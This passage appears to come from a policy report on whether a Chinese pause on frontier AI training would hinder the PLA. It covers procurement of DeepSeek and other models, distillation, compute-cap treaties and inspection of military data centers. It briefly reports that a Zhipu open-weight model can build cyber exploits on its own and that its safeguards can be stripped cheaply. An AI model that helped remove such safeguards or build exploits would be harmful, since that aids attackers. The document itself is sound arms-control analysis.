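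The study is limited to unclassified material. The researchers did not count requests by technique, because many notices were too vague or covered several techniques at once, so the study does not show what share of the PLA's demand is for language models. They also did not know whether the projects produced anything that worked. The notices are no longer online, which makes it hard for others to check how the researchers read them.

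The PLA seems to publish these notices largely to attract commercial suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry, so a collection of them will show demand for commercial technology but omit whatever the PLA orders quietly from its own institutes. The notices are therefore only weak evidence that the PLA has no alternative to the companies' models, though they are good evidence that it wants them.

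The collection also ends just before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. McFaul and Bresnick describe several later requests. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practice attack and defense, and wanted it to work with "DeepSeek and other large models". In August 2025, another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that could translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda aimed at an enemy's morale. The examples come from a larger CSET study of the PLA's procurement of language models, which McFaul and Bresnick called forthcoming. CSET does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so there are no totals or trends to accompany the examples.

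Newer notices came to light on November 20, 2026, when two committees of the US House of Representatives released a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The inquiry was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, and its Republican chairmen wanted new restrictions.

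The military records in the report are still useful because they show how the PLA intends to run the models. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account by the Indian news agency IANS, describes several. In October 2024, the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network where it could adapt them for local use. In January 2026, it wanted servers that could handle development with Qwen and DeepSeek, as part of an "intelligent command information system". In a request for comments issued in May, it required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work entirely on an internal network without internet access, where they would help write software and build AI agents. In a July notice, it sought help with medical records.

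Another July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote both phrases from the Anhui request of March 2025, so CSET and the committees may have found the same project, and including both reports risks counting it twice.

The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies generally use that phrase for a judgment that is plausible and credibly sourced but not firmly corroborated. According to IANS, the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage, which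 would make it an obvious customer for Zhipu's models, but the visitors could also have come to warn the company about its own security. If a channel exists, the bureau could use it to get technical help or even unpublished models without leaving a trace in procurement records.

### Contracts, pilots and working systems

A request shows that some unit wanted a system. A contract award also shows that a supplier promised to deliver it, but neither shows that soldiers use it.

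The best source on contract awards is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Jamestown found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement platform over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. It also found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build them. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers built around Huawei chips and may work on classified projects. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so the DeepSeek documents are a tiny part of what the PLA buys. In *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but it could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

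There is little evidence of actual use. According to Jamestown, some pilot projects were under way by the autumn of 2025. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. This is real use by a defense institution, but it is very different from a combat unit depending on the model. Police forces also had pilot projects, but mostly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Jamestown called adoption "nascent". A year later, the House committees cited further procurement notices but identified no live military operation that had used DeepSeek.

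This weakens the argument that a civilian slowdown would affect the military in practice in the short run, but perhaps strengthens it in the long run. An army that barely uses language models would lose little from a pause today. It may come to depend on them, and the supply of new models would then matter much more.

### How a commercial model becomes a military one

Supplying a model is simple, at least when its weights are open. An engineer can download the parameters, which for DeepSeek's R1 come to about 700 gigabytes, copy them to a portable drive, and carry the drive to a network with no internet connection.

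The unit next needs servers that can run the model on the isolated network. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold all of R1, but the laboratory wanted to run two much smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen-32B and one it called DeepSeek-70B, to help simulate electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. The second is probably a model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Llama, an American model from Meta.

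A general model contains little information about a particular unit's work, so the unit adapts it. The simplest way is to connect the model, without changing its parameters, to a store of military documents that it can search before answering. The unit can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the work. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defense research institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and public material, according to Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company.

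Fine-tuning costs very little next to the original training. Suppose the laboratory wanted to train Qwen-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens of military text, something like 150,000 pages. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could finish this in about an hour, but they would need around 15 years for a training run as large as Kimi K2's. A unit with a modest budget can therefore do a lot with somebody else's model but cannot train one like it. Other parts of the PLA have more chips than this laboratory asked for, and this comparison does not show whether they could train a frontier model of their own.

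The last step, and probably the slowest, is to connect the model to something useful, such as an intelligence database or the software that a commander uses to direct drones. Targeting needs particular care because a poor choice of target may kill the wrong people, whereas an analyst can correct a poor translation. In papers that Jamestown cites, specialists in China's defense institutes complain of unstable results, delays on damaged networks and "over-aggressive target assignments", and they want humans to keep authority over the system.

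A ban on large training runs would affect only the start of this process, by depriving the PLA of new models to download. The later steps could continue. The companies that install models on military servers mostly do not develop frontier models, so a pause might not apply to them. The PLA could become considerably better at using AI during a pause just by making fuller use of the models it already has.

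### Models already in circulation

The obvious objection to this argument is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Any models Chinese companies published before the pause would remain on military servers, and by late 2026 these include some powerful ones.

In their foreword to the joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen describe Zhipu's newest open-weight model. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. According to the chairmen, anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Even if a pause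 began tomorrow, the PLA's hackers would keep this model permanently.

How fast an old model loses its value depends on the job. A model that translates Ukrainian well today will translate it just as well in three years. A hacking model loses value faster because its usefulness depends on what the other side can do. If American defenders kept getting better models, they could find and fix the flaws that Zhipu's model exploits, and the PLA would need something newer to keep up. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, so old tools would keep working against them.

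The objection is therefore right about present capability but does not settle what happens later. It may also weaken if China's most powerful models stop being freely downloadable, as Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*. PLA units would then no longer get the best models automatically and would have to ask the companies for copies or access. The PLA would depend more directly on the companies, and a pause at the companies would be easier to notice. Outsiders would also find it harder to know which models the PLA had, since a private transfer leaves no public download page.

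### American models as teachers

Chinese military researchers can also learn from foreign models, whose development a Chinese pause would not slow. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents for a July 2026 investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed over 60 of the papers. They show that researchers with ties to the PLA and other military institutions widely use distillation.

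Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, needed a model that could work with sensitive military source code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely within military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training examples for a system that monitors social media.

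These examples could be more alarming. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, three years before the unit's paper appeared in 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. But the examples show that the method works without the American company's cooperation. Anthropic says it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China.

Distillation would only partly make up for a pause at home. It requires a student model as well as a teacher, and the best students available to the PLA are Chinese companies' open-weight models. A pause would stop the supply of better students. Researchers could keep improving the old ones with answers from newer American models, but there is a limit to how much a small or outdated student can learn. The companies are also probably better at distillation than a PLA unit. The House chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers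 using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, though Moonshot has denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3. If the companies stopped turning those outputs into new models, the PLA would have to do more of that work itself.

The PLA could also download foreign open-weight models. Recorded Future considers it very likely that the PLA has already used models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project, alongside Chinese ones. At the moment, foreign open-weight models would often be worse than the Chinese ones. According to the joint report, the United States has no open-weight competitor to the Chinese models at the price and performance that customers want.

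All these foreign sources would matter most if China paused alone, because American models would keep improving and there would be steadily more to learn from them. Under a joint pause, American models would stop improving too. Beijing has refused even a coordinated slowdown, so a unilateral one seems less likely than a joint one.

### Tasks that need no frontier model

Much military AI would continue as before because it doesn't need frontier models. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to recognize ships in satellite images, predict tides and fog, track vehicles near bases, and identify people from a photograph of the side of the face. Models for jobs like these are usually small enough to train on one or two servers. Getting the data tends to be the hard part. A developer who wants to recognize an American submarine by its sound needs recordings of American submarines, which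 DeepSeek does not have.

A drone's software must also be small enough to run on board, because the drone has little power to spare and may lose contact with its base. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model until a drone could analyze live video by itself, according to AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters investigation. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a target-recognition model, which they tested in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Neither case, as Reuters describes it, involved an American language model.

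Chinese military authors disagree about whether large language models belong on drones and small autonomous vehicles. Jamestown cites one paper that describes DeepSeek as small enough for drones. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy think DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small autonomous vehicles and suggest its V3 as a more compact choice. But R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, and neither would fit on a small drone. Papers like these show that not every PLA publication on AI can be taken as a description of what the army can do.

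Frontier models might still indirectly help engineers develop small models. They can write code, label images and generate training examples. In the May notice, the PLA wanted commercial models partly for developing software. A pause would slow the growth of that help but would not stop engineers from training vision models.

A pause would therefore have the most effect on hacking, intelligence analysis, planning, and research and development, where a more capable general model is directly useful, and little effect on sensing or most of what a drone does on board. It is impossible to say which group is larger without a count of PLA projects by technique, and even a count would not show which group would matter more in a war.

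### How long a pause would take to be felt

The PLA would keep everything it already had when a pause began. The loss would come later, when units received systems built on older models than they would have otherwise. None of the sources estimates how long this would take, but the dates in the procurement records allow a rough estimate.

| Interval | Rough length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the pause to the first release that companies miss | 0–6 months | An assumption; companies might have a new model almost ready |
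| From a model's release to a PLA request that names it | 2–4 months | DeepSeek's R1 family appeared in January 2025; McFaul and Bresnick describe DeepSeek requests from March and May |
| From contract to delivery of a prototype | 3–6 months | Common deadlines in the requests that Probasco and colleagues read |
| From prototype to wide use | Unknown | No public figures |

The first three intervals add up to between 5 and 16 months. The delay would be shortest if the pause stopped a company from publishing a model that was ready on the day it began. It would be nearer the longer end if the pause banned only training, because companies could still publish models they had already trained.

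The estimate is uncertain, and three problems with it suggest that the real delay would be longer. R1 was unusually famous, and PLA units may take longer to notice an ordinary release. The March notice specified DeepSeek but not a version. The deadline in a request is also only a target, and defense suppliers in most countries miss such deadlines. The delay could be shorter for a unit that skipped procurement and downloaded the newest model for its analysts. That unit's loss would begin with the first missed release.

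The same intervals suggest that, in normal times, a PLA prototype delivered on deadline uses a model that is five to ten months old. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Adding that lag to the model's age puts the prototype 12 to 17 months behind the best American models. If China alone stopped for a year while American companies kept their usual pace, the gap for later prototypes would grow to around two years or a little more. The House chairmen argue that a gap of about six months no longer holds in cybersecurity, so both estimates of the prototypes' lag are probably too high in that field.

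Even after a pause ended, the companies would need months to train the models they had put off, and the PLA would then need more months to adapt them. If the companies had spent the pause on smaller experiments, they might catch up faster, and the PLA would be delayed by less than the full length of the pause.

Short pauses would hardly matter to the army. A three-month halt could end before it had set back a single PLA prototype, and a delay like the six weeks or more that Anthropic announced would be too small to notice among the ordinary delays of military procurement. A two-year halt would be different, because by the end of it PLA units would probably have learned to use their existing models well and begun to run into those models' limits, though the army would also have had that time to look for another source.

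## The case for limits that apply whoever owns the computers

An army with two years to find another source of models might train its own, and a pause that covered only companies would not stop it. People who expect this have good reason to distrust any rule that depends on classifying work as "civilian". Under military-civil fusion, a contract can move a data center or a team of engineers from commercial to defense work, so Beijing could relabel whatever it wanted to keep running. A limit on the size of a training run or a chip cluster would apply to DeepSeek, Peng Cheng Laboratory and a PLA institute alike, however their work was classified.

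Nobody seems to have argued for a Chinese pause in quite this form. The most detailed proposals for limits that apply regardless of ownership come from people who fear AI itself, and they would presumably want the same limits even if China had no fusion policy.

### A cap on every large training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the strictest proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

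The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the number used to train Kimi K2. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² in advance, with all the code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve it in writing at the site. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ calculations of further training.

Each state promises not to conduct forbidden runs itself and not to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The first promise would cover the PLA and the Ministry of State Security as parts of the state, and the second would cover companies. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for work it considers safe, but either government could veto them. The examples include self-driving cars and medical technology but not defense.

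The draft also requires states to place every chip cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The PLA laboratory that sought exactly 16 that May would not be covered if it had no others.

Most of the fine-tuning that PLA units seem to want would also escape. A unit that trained Alibaba's Qwen-32B further on its own documents would reach the reporting threshold only at

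10²² ÷ (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 52 billion tokens,

which is about 500 times the 100 million tokens in the earlier example. Even this severe treaty would therefore let the PLA keep adapting the models it has. It would stop the army from training a large replacement for the models that companies were no longer allowed to build, and that is the gap a civilian pause leaves open.

A fixed cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a run at the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2026 could roughly match what Kimi K2 achieved with three times as much computation a year earlier. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Such a ban would be much harder to check in a military laboratory than a cap on computation, because a few researchers with ordinary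 computers can do useful work on algorithms.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, covers how states could check compliance with whatever limits they chose. It includes only uses of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, whoever owns the chips, and the party proving compliance can be a company or a government. One rule it mentions would restrict frontier models specialized for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the use of weapons data in training. The researchers warn that their methods would not necessarily catch small models, which may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

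The two thresholds are far apart. A secret training run the size of Kimi K2's would be well above MIRI's cap, but if it used 2,000 H100s, it would barely reach the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to verify. A higher threshold is easier to enforce and doesn't restrict ordinary military computing, but it also leaves room to train a fairly capable model in secret.

### From declaration to search

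Verification starts with each government declaring its clusters above the agreed size, including those of its armed forces, and saying what they are for. Declaring a classified facility would be awkward but perhaps bearable. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though that information could have helped an attacker. Declaring a PLA cluster would reveal that it existed and roughly how powerful it was, but not what models it held.

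Next, inspectors account for the chips. Under the MIRI draft, each state would keep a register of chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. The register would be more intrusive for a military than the first declaration, since it would show when a secret program was expanding and where its hardware came from.

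The most serious problems arise when inspectors check what a declared cluster is doing. They must establish that it ran the work its owner reported, that this work obeyed the rules, and that no large job went unreported. Baker and colleagues suggest doing much of this on a separate "trusted cluster". The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, while the state under inspection would bring its models, data and code and control what information left the site. Inspectors could rerun random segments of a declared training run to see whether the results matched, and might leave with only a pass or fail result. Power meters at the original data center would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing.

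A company might accept this if it trusted the equipment. A military would have to bring models trained on intelligence reports or weapons data into a room of computers supplied by its main rival, and allow monitoring devices near its own machines. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose that both sides examine and agree on the same simple designs, then take apart random samples of the devices.

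Some classified computers also do work unrelated to language models, such as simulating weapons. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the chips were not training a language model. The owner could move the other work to ordinary processors, though this would have drawbacks, or let inspectors examine the code or how data moved between chips. Such an inspection might reveal too much about the weapon.

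Scher and colleagues propose lighter treatment for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. They concede that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other parties may find special treatment unfair. But they do not exempt military data centers. If the technical body decided that it could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off and let someone verify that it stayed off. That would probably be unacceptable for a working military cluster unless the owner had other machines to use.

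Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical solutions for verifying compliance are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centers can often take their place. This is encouraging for commercial sites, but access is what the owner of a classified site least wants to give. Monitoring how models are used is a separate problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on detecting unauthorized development and leaves unauthorized deployment, for example in military research, to future work.

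The last step is to search for clusters that nobody declared. MIRI's researchers estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of training and how hard they would be to find:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
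| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | May become quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

The times assume efficient training, so real projects would take longer. The 1,000-chip row is the worrying one because a cluster of that size could break the limit in less than two weeks and might escape notice. Large sites are easier to find because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Investigators would depend more on purchase records and human sources to find smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think that even classified programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point, but they acknowledge that rivals may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities.

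The draft treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, including PLA sites in China's case. A Chinese veto would look suspicious, but it would not show whether China was hiding a training program or protecting a legitimate secret.

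Baker and colleagues argue that the weakest step in verification largely determines the chance of detection, because a government that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch nine in ten violations at declared clusters but only two in ten at undeclared ones. A careful government would cheat at an undeclared cluster, so the overall chance of detection would be close to two in ten. If a treaty exempted military sites from inspection altogether, the government could simply give the cluster to its army and would not need to hide it.

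### Keeping military AI recognizable

Some analysts conclude that because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, governments should make them easier to distinguish. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the civilian and military versions of a technology are so alike and so widespread that checking an agreement would expose military and economic secrets. They consider attempts to control AI itself hopeless.

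One proposal is for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on visible differences between military and civilian systems. Military AI might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips, or stay on networks cut off from civilian ones. It might also have to show how it reached a decision in a way people could follow. The cartel would withhold advanced military AI from countries that refused to comply. Companies would join partly because governments are big customers and partly because they would not want competitors to write the rules without them.

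Vaynman and Volpe support the idea with the history of rockets. Early in the space age, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Their militaries then put missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish. Neither country made these choices for arms control. Governments could likewise make choices about AI now that would keep its military uses recognizable later.

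The cartel would not slow military AI, and Vaynman and Volpe do not intend it to. It would help a Chinese civilian pause indirectly. If PLA systems were clearly marked and separate, Washington would have a better idea of which systems the pause did not cover, and the two governments could later agree on limits for particular weapons.

The PLA's practices make this separation difficult. In May 2026 it sought commercial models for an internal network. The network would be separate, as the cartel might require, but the models would be the same ones civilians use. The PLA could watermark its copies, though foreigners would have to see them to know that it had. Vaynman and Volpe envisage regular audits of military AI and monitoring of the places where militaries develop it, so their plan faces much the same problem of military secrecy that led them to reject conventional arms control.

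They acknowledge that the cartel needs two conditions: being first to build AI of human-level ability must not give one state the means to eliminate its adversaries, and any advantage from cheating must be small and short-lived. This view of AI is much less alarmed than MIRI's. A government that held it would have less reason to order a pause, and a government frightened enough to stop its own companies would probably doubt that the conditions held. The cartel therefore suits a world of steady competition better than one in which China has halted frontier training.

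### Starting with the companies

A more modest position is that Beijing should first pause AI development at its companies and leave the military for later negotiations. The argument is mostly practical, since the companies' largest data centers are hard to hide and foreigners can check a good deal without entering a military base. A pause might also slow the PLA indirectly, even if the PLA promised nothing.

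No proposal described here recommends a civilian-only pause, but Scher and colleagues offer some support for starting with a partial limit. They suggest that states might declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, followed by smaller ones. They compare this to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They order clusters by size, not ownership, though the first sites declared would probably be mostly commercial.

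It also makes sense to test the equipment at companies first. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, including voluntary ones with companies, and describe one in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used chip features meant to keep each side's information secret from the other. A few years of such work at commercial data centers might produce devices that a military could at least consider. Without it, the first serious trial would take place at military sites, where a failure would do the most harm.

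The drawback of a partial limit is that it gives a government time to prepare for the full one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach may create more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. A civilian-only pause would also tempt the PLA to acquire clusters during the first stage, while doing so was lawful. By the time negotiators reached the second stage, the PLA might have a training program it did not want to give up and officials whose careers depended on it.

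How much this matters depends on how long the first stage lasts. If the second stage followed within a year, the PLA would have lost little and might have built few models of its own. A civilian pause with no date for the second stage would give the PLA a reason to build its own models and time to do it.

Beijing could also reduce suspicion during the first stage without admitting inspectors. In one illustrative path to their treaty, Scher and colleagues have the United States and China confidentially exchange information each year about their most consequential AI systems. Each side would describe the systems' purposes and abilities, the hardware they used, and the locations and capacities of the data centers, but would keep model parameters and algorithms to itself. If the exchanges included military systems, Washington could compare China's account with its own intelligence. An incomplete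 list might mislead Washington for a while, but Beijing would run some risk of being caught in a specific lie.

### The secrecy of military computers

The chief objection to any limit that covers the military is that no major military has agreed to let a rival inspect its classified computing. Vaynman and Volpe offer a good explanation. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors who study a military AI system may learn how those forces find targets or plan operations. They think the harm from revealing such secrets would always outweigh the benefits of restraint.

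That "always" is too strong, because inspectors do not need to see everything. Verifying that a cluster is switched off reveals almost nothing about the models stored on it. Limits on training could also reveal little, because training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest slower connections between chips, which would let a site use its models but not train large new ones. A PLA command center that only wanted to run Qwen could accept slower cables without showing anyone its prompts. This is a much smaller request than handing over code, although someone would still have to check the cables, and a better training method could weaken the restriction.

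Better equipment might eventually make deeper checks tolerable. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They say much the same work is needed whatever rule states want to verify, so governments could begin it before they agree on a limit or trust each other.

Whistleblowers are the other possible source of information. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential whistleblowers. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid retaliation against them and offer them asylum. But a military laboratory can choose its staff for loyalty and tell each of them only part of the plan. A Chinese researcher who reported a classified program would also take an enormous risk, whatever protection the treaty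 promised. If AI did more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know about the project.

The remaining reply is that frightened governments may accept what they now refuse. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation between Washington and Moscow that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and suggest that an AI disaster or near miss could have a similar effect. This is possible, but the proposal would then depend on an event nobody should want. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

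The United States would have to give up secrecy too. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had deployed Claude in a top-secret environment to help the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, evaluate risks. If that agency had a large enough cluster, a treaty that applied regardless of ownership would require the United States to declare the cluster and accept some form of monitoring. China would be entitled to all the information that the treaty's technical body collected.

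## How well military-civil fusion works in practice

People who fear that Beijing would relabel a commercial data center as a military one are assuming that military-civil fusion works. Strong fusion would make the army's progress in AI depend more on progress at commercial companies, but it would also make those companies' idle resources easier to take over. Weak fusion would have the opposite effects. Researchers disagree about how strong fusion is, partly because they measure different things. Some count the private companies that sell to the PLA, while others study how hard it is for private companies to enter the military market and how much of the contract money reaches them.

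### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2025 study of suppliers by McFaul and colleagues at CSET. They collected 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 that named the winner of an AI-related contract, usually with a PLA unit as the buyer. Their selection method and broad definition of "AI-related" were similar to those in CSET's later study of PLA requests, but they left out medical systems. In all, 3,789 organizations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the ownership, age and location of the 338 that had won at least two, counting a subsidiary's wins as its parent's.

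Nearly three quarters of the 338 were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership:

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

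(The contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their total and average values.)

The private companies won the most contracts, but the state companies won most of the money. Research institutes inside the state arms groups won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million, more than the 243 nontraditional vendors won in total. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state firms or defense-linked research institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90. The most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech and data company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

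These purchases are a small part of what the PLA buys. The 2,090 awards with stated values totaled $535.5 million over two years, which would be little more than 0.1 percent of China's military spending even if China spent only $200 billion a year. McFaul and colleagues had no classified documents and do not claim that the notices are representative of the PLA's AI purchases.

The "three quarters" figure also covers only organizations that won more than one contract. Another 1,222 organizations won one contract each, together about 43 percent of the total, and the researchers did not classify them. Many are probably small private companies, which would raise the private share, but nobody has published the count.

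Ownership is also hard to judge, because the researchers relied on what companies say about themselves. They count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because its former parent, iFlytek, gave up its shares in 2021, but the people behind the new owners included iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is another borderline case. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested heavily. It later sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. The sale was a success for fusion, but Tengden's state funding and its founder's background in a state design institute gave it advantages that most startups lack.

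McFaul and colleagues also found that all three types of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts they bid for, and took this as evidence against the idea that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each notice lists at most three bidders, as the researchers acknowledge. The calculation also covers only organizations that won at least twice, so it would leave out a private company that bid many times and always lost.

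The study also does not prove that fusion policy produced the pattern, and its researchers say the cause is unclear. Two thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, when China's whole technology industry was growing fast, and many would probably have looked for government customers even without the policy. The period covered is too short to show the cause. Notices from early 2023 are missing, so only the last eight months of each year can be compared fairly. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent. (The study reports 16 percent, which does not match its own counts.) The stated value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. Both figures cover all suppliers, so they do not show whether the private share was growing.

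An older study suggests that the role of small private suppliers may not have grown much. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records. Most of the 273 suppliers it identified were private technology companies founded after 2010, and many had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly. The two studies chose their contracts differently, so the difference between their numbers is not a reliable measure of change. For example, *Harnessed Lightning* estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about three times the value of all the priced awards in the later study's two years. The gap exists because the first figure estimates total spending while the second adds up published prices, not because spending collapsed. Still, small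 private suppliers were clearly common in 2020, before the period in which CSET describes them as "emerging".

### Suppliers are not frontier developers

Most of these companies are far from frontier AI. PIESAT, for example, sells satellite-data and simulation software, and Chengdu JOUAV makes drones. In the group, 214 firms have less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum that shareholders have committed to invest), and all but six of them are nontraditional vendors. A company of that size can adapt a model but could not pay for a frontier training run.

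The locations of the suppliers' headquarters support the same conclusion. McFaul and colleagues located 331 of the 338 suppliers and found only five in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Over a quarter are in Beijing, but that figure is harder to interpret because most of the big arms groups are based there, as well as Zhipu and Moonshot.

A thriving market of small suppliers shows that the PLA can buy from the private sector, but it doesn't show that the PLA has close ties to the frontier laboratories whose work a pause would stop. Even if fusion failed completely at those laboratories, the PLA would still get the open-weight models they publish. Close ties would matter much more if the PLA wanted an unpublished model or help from the engineers who built it.

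### Why private companies stay out

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made the best-known skeptical case in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief for the Center for a New American Security. They argued that American officials mistook a goal for something China had already achieved, and that Chinese leaders talked about fusion so much because it was going slowly. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010.

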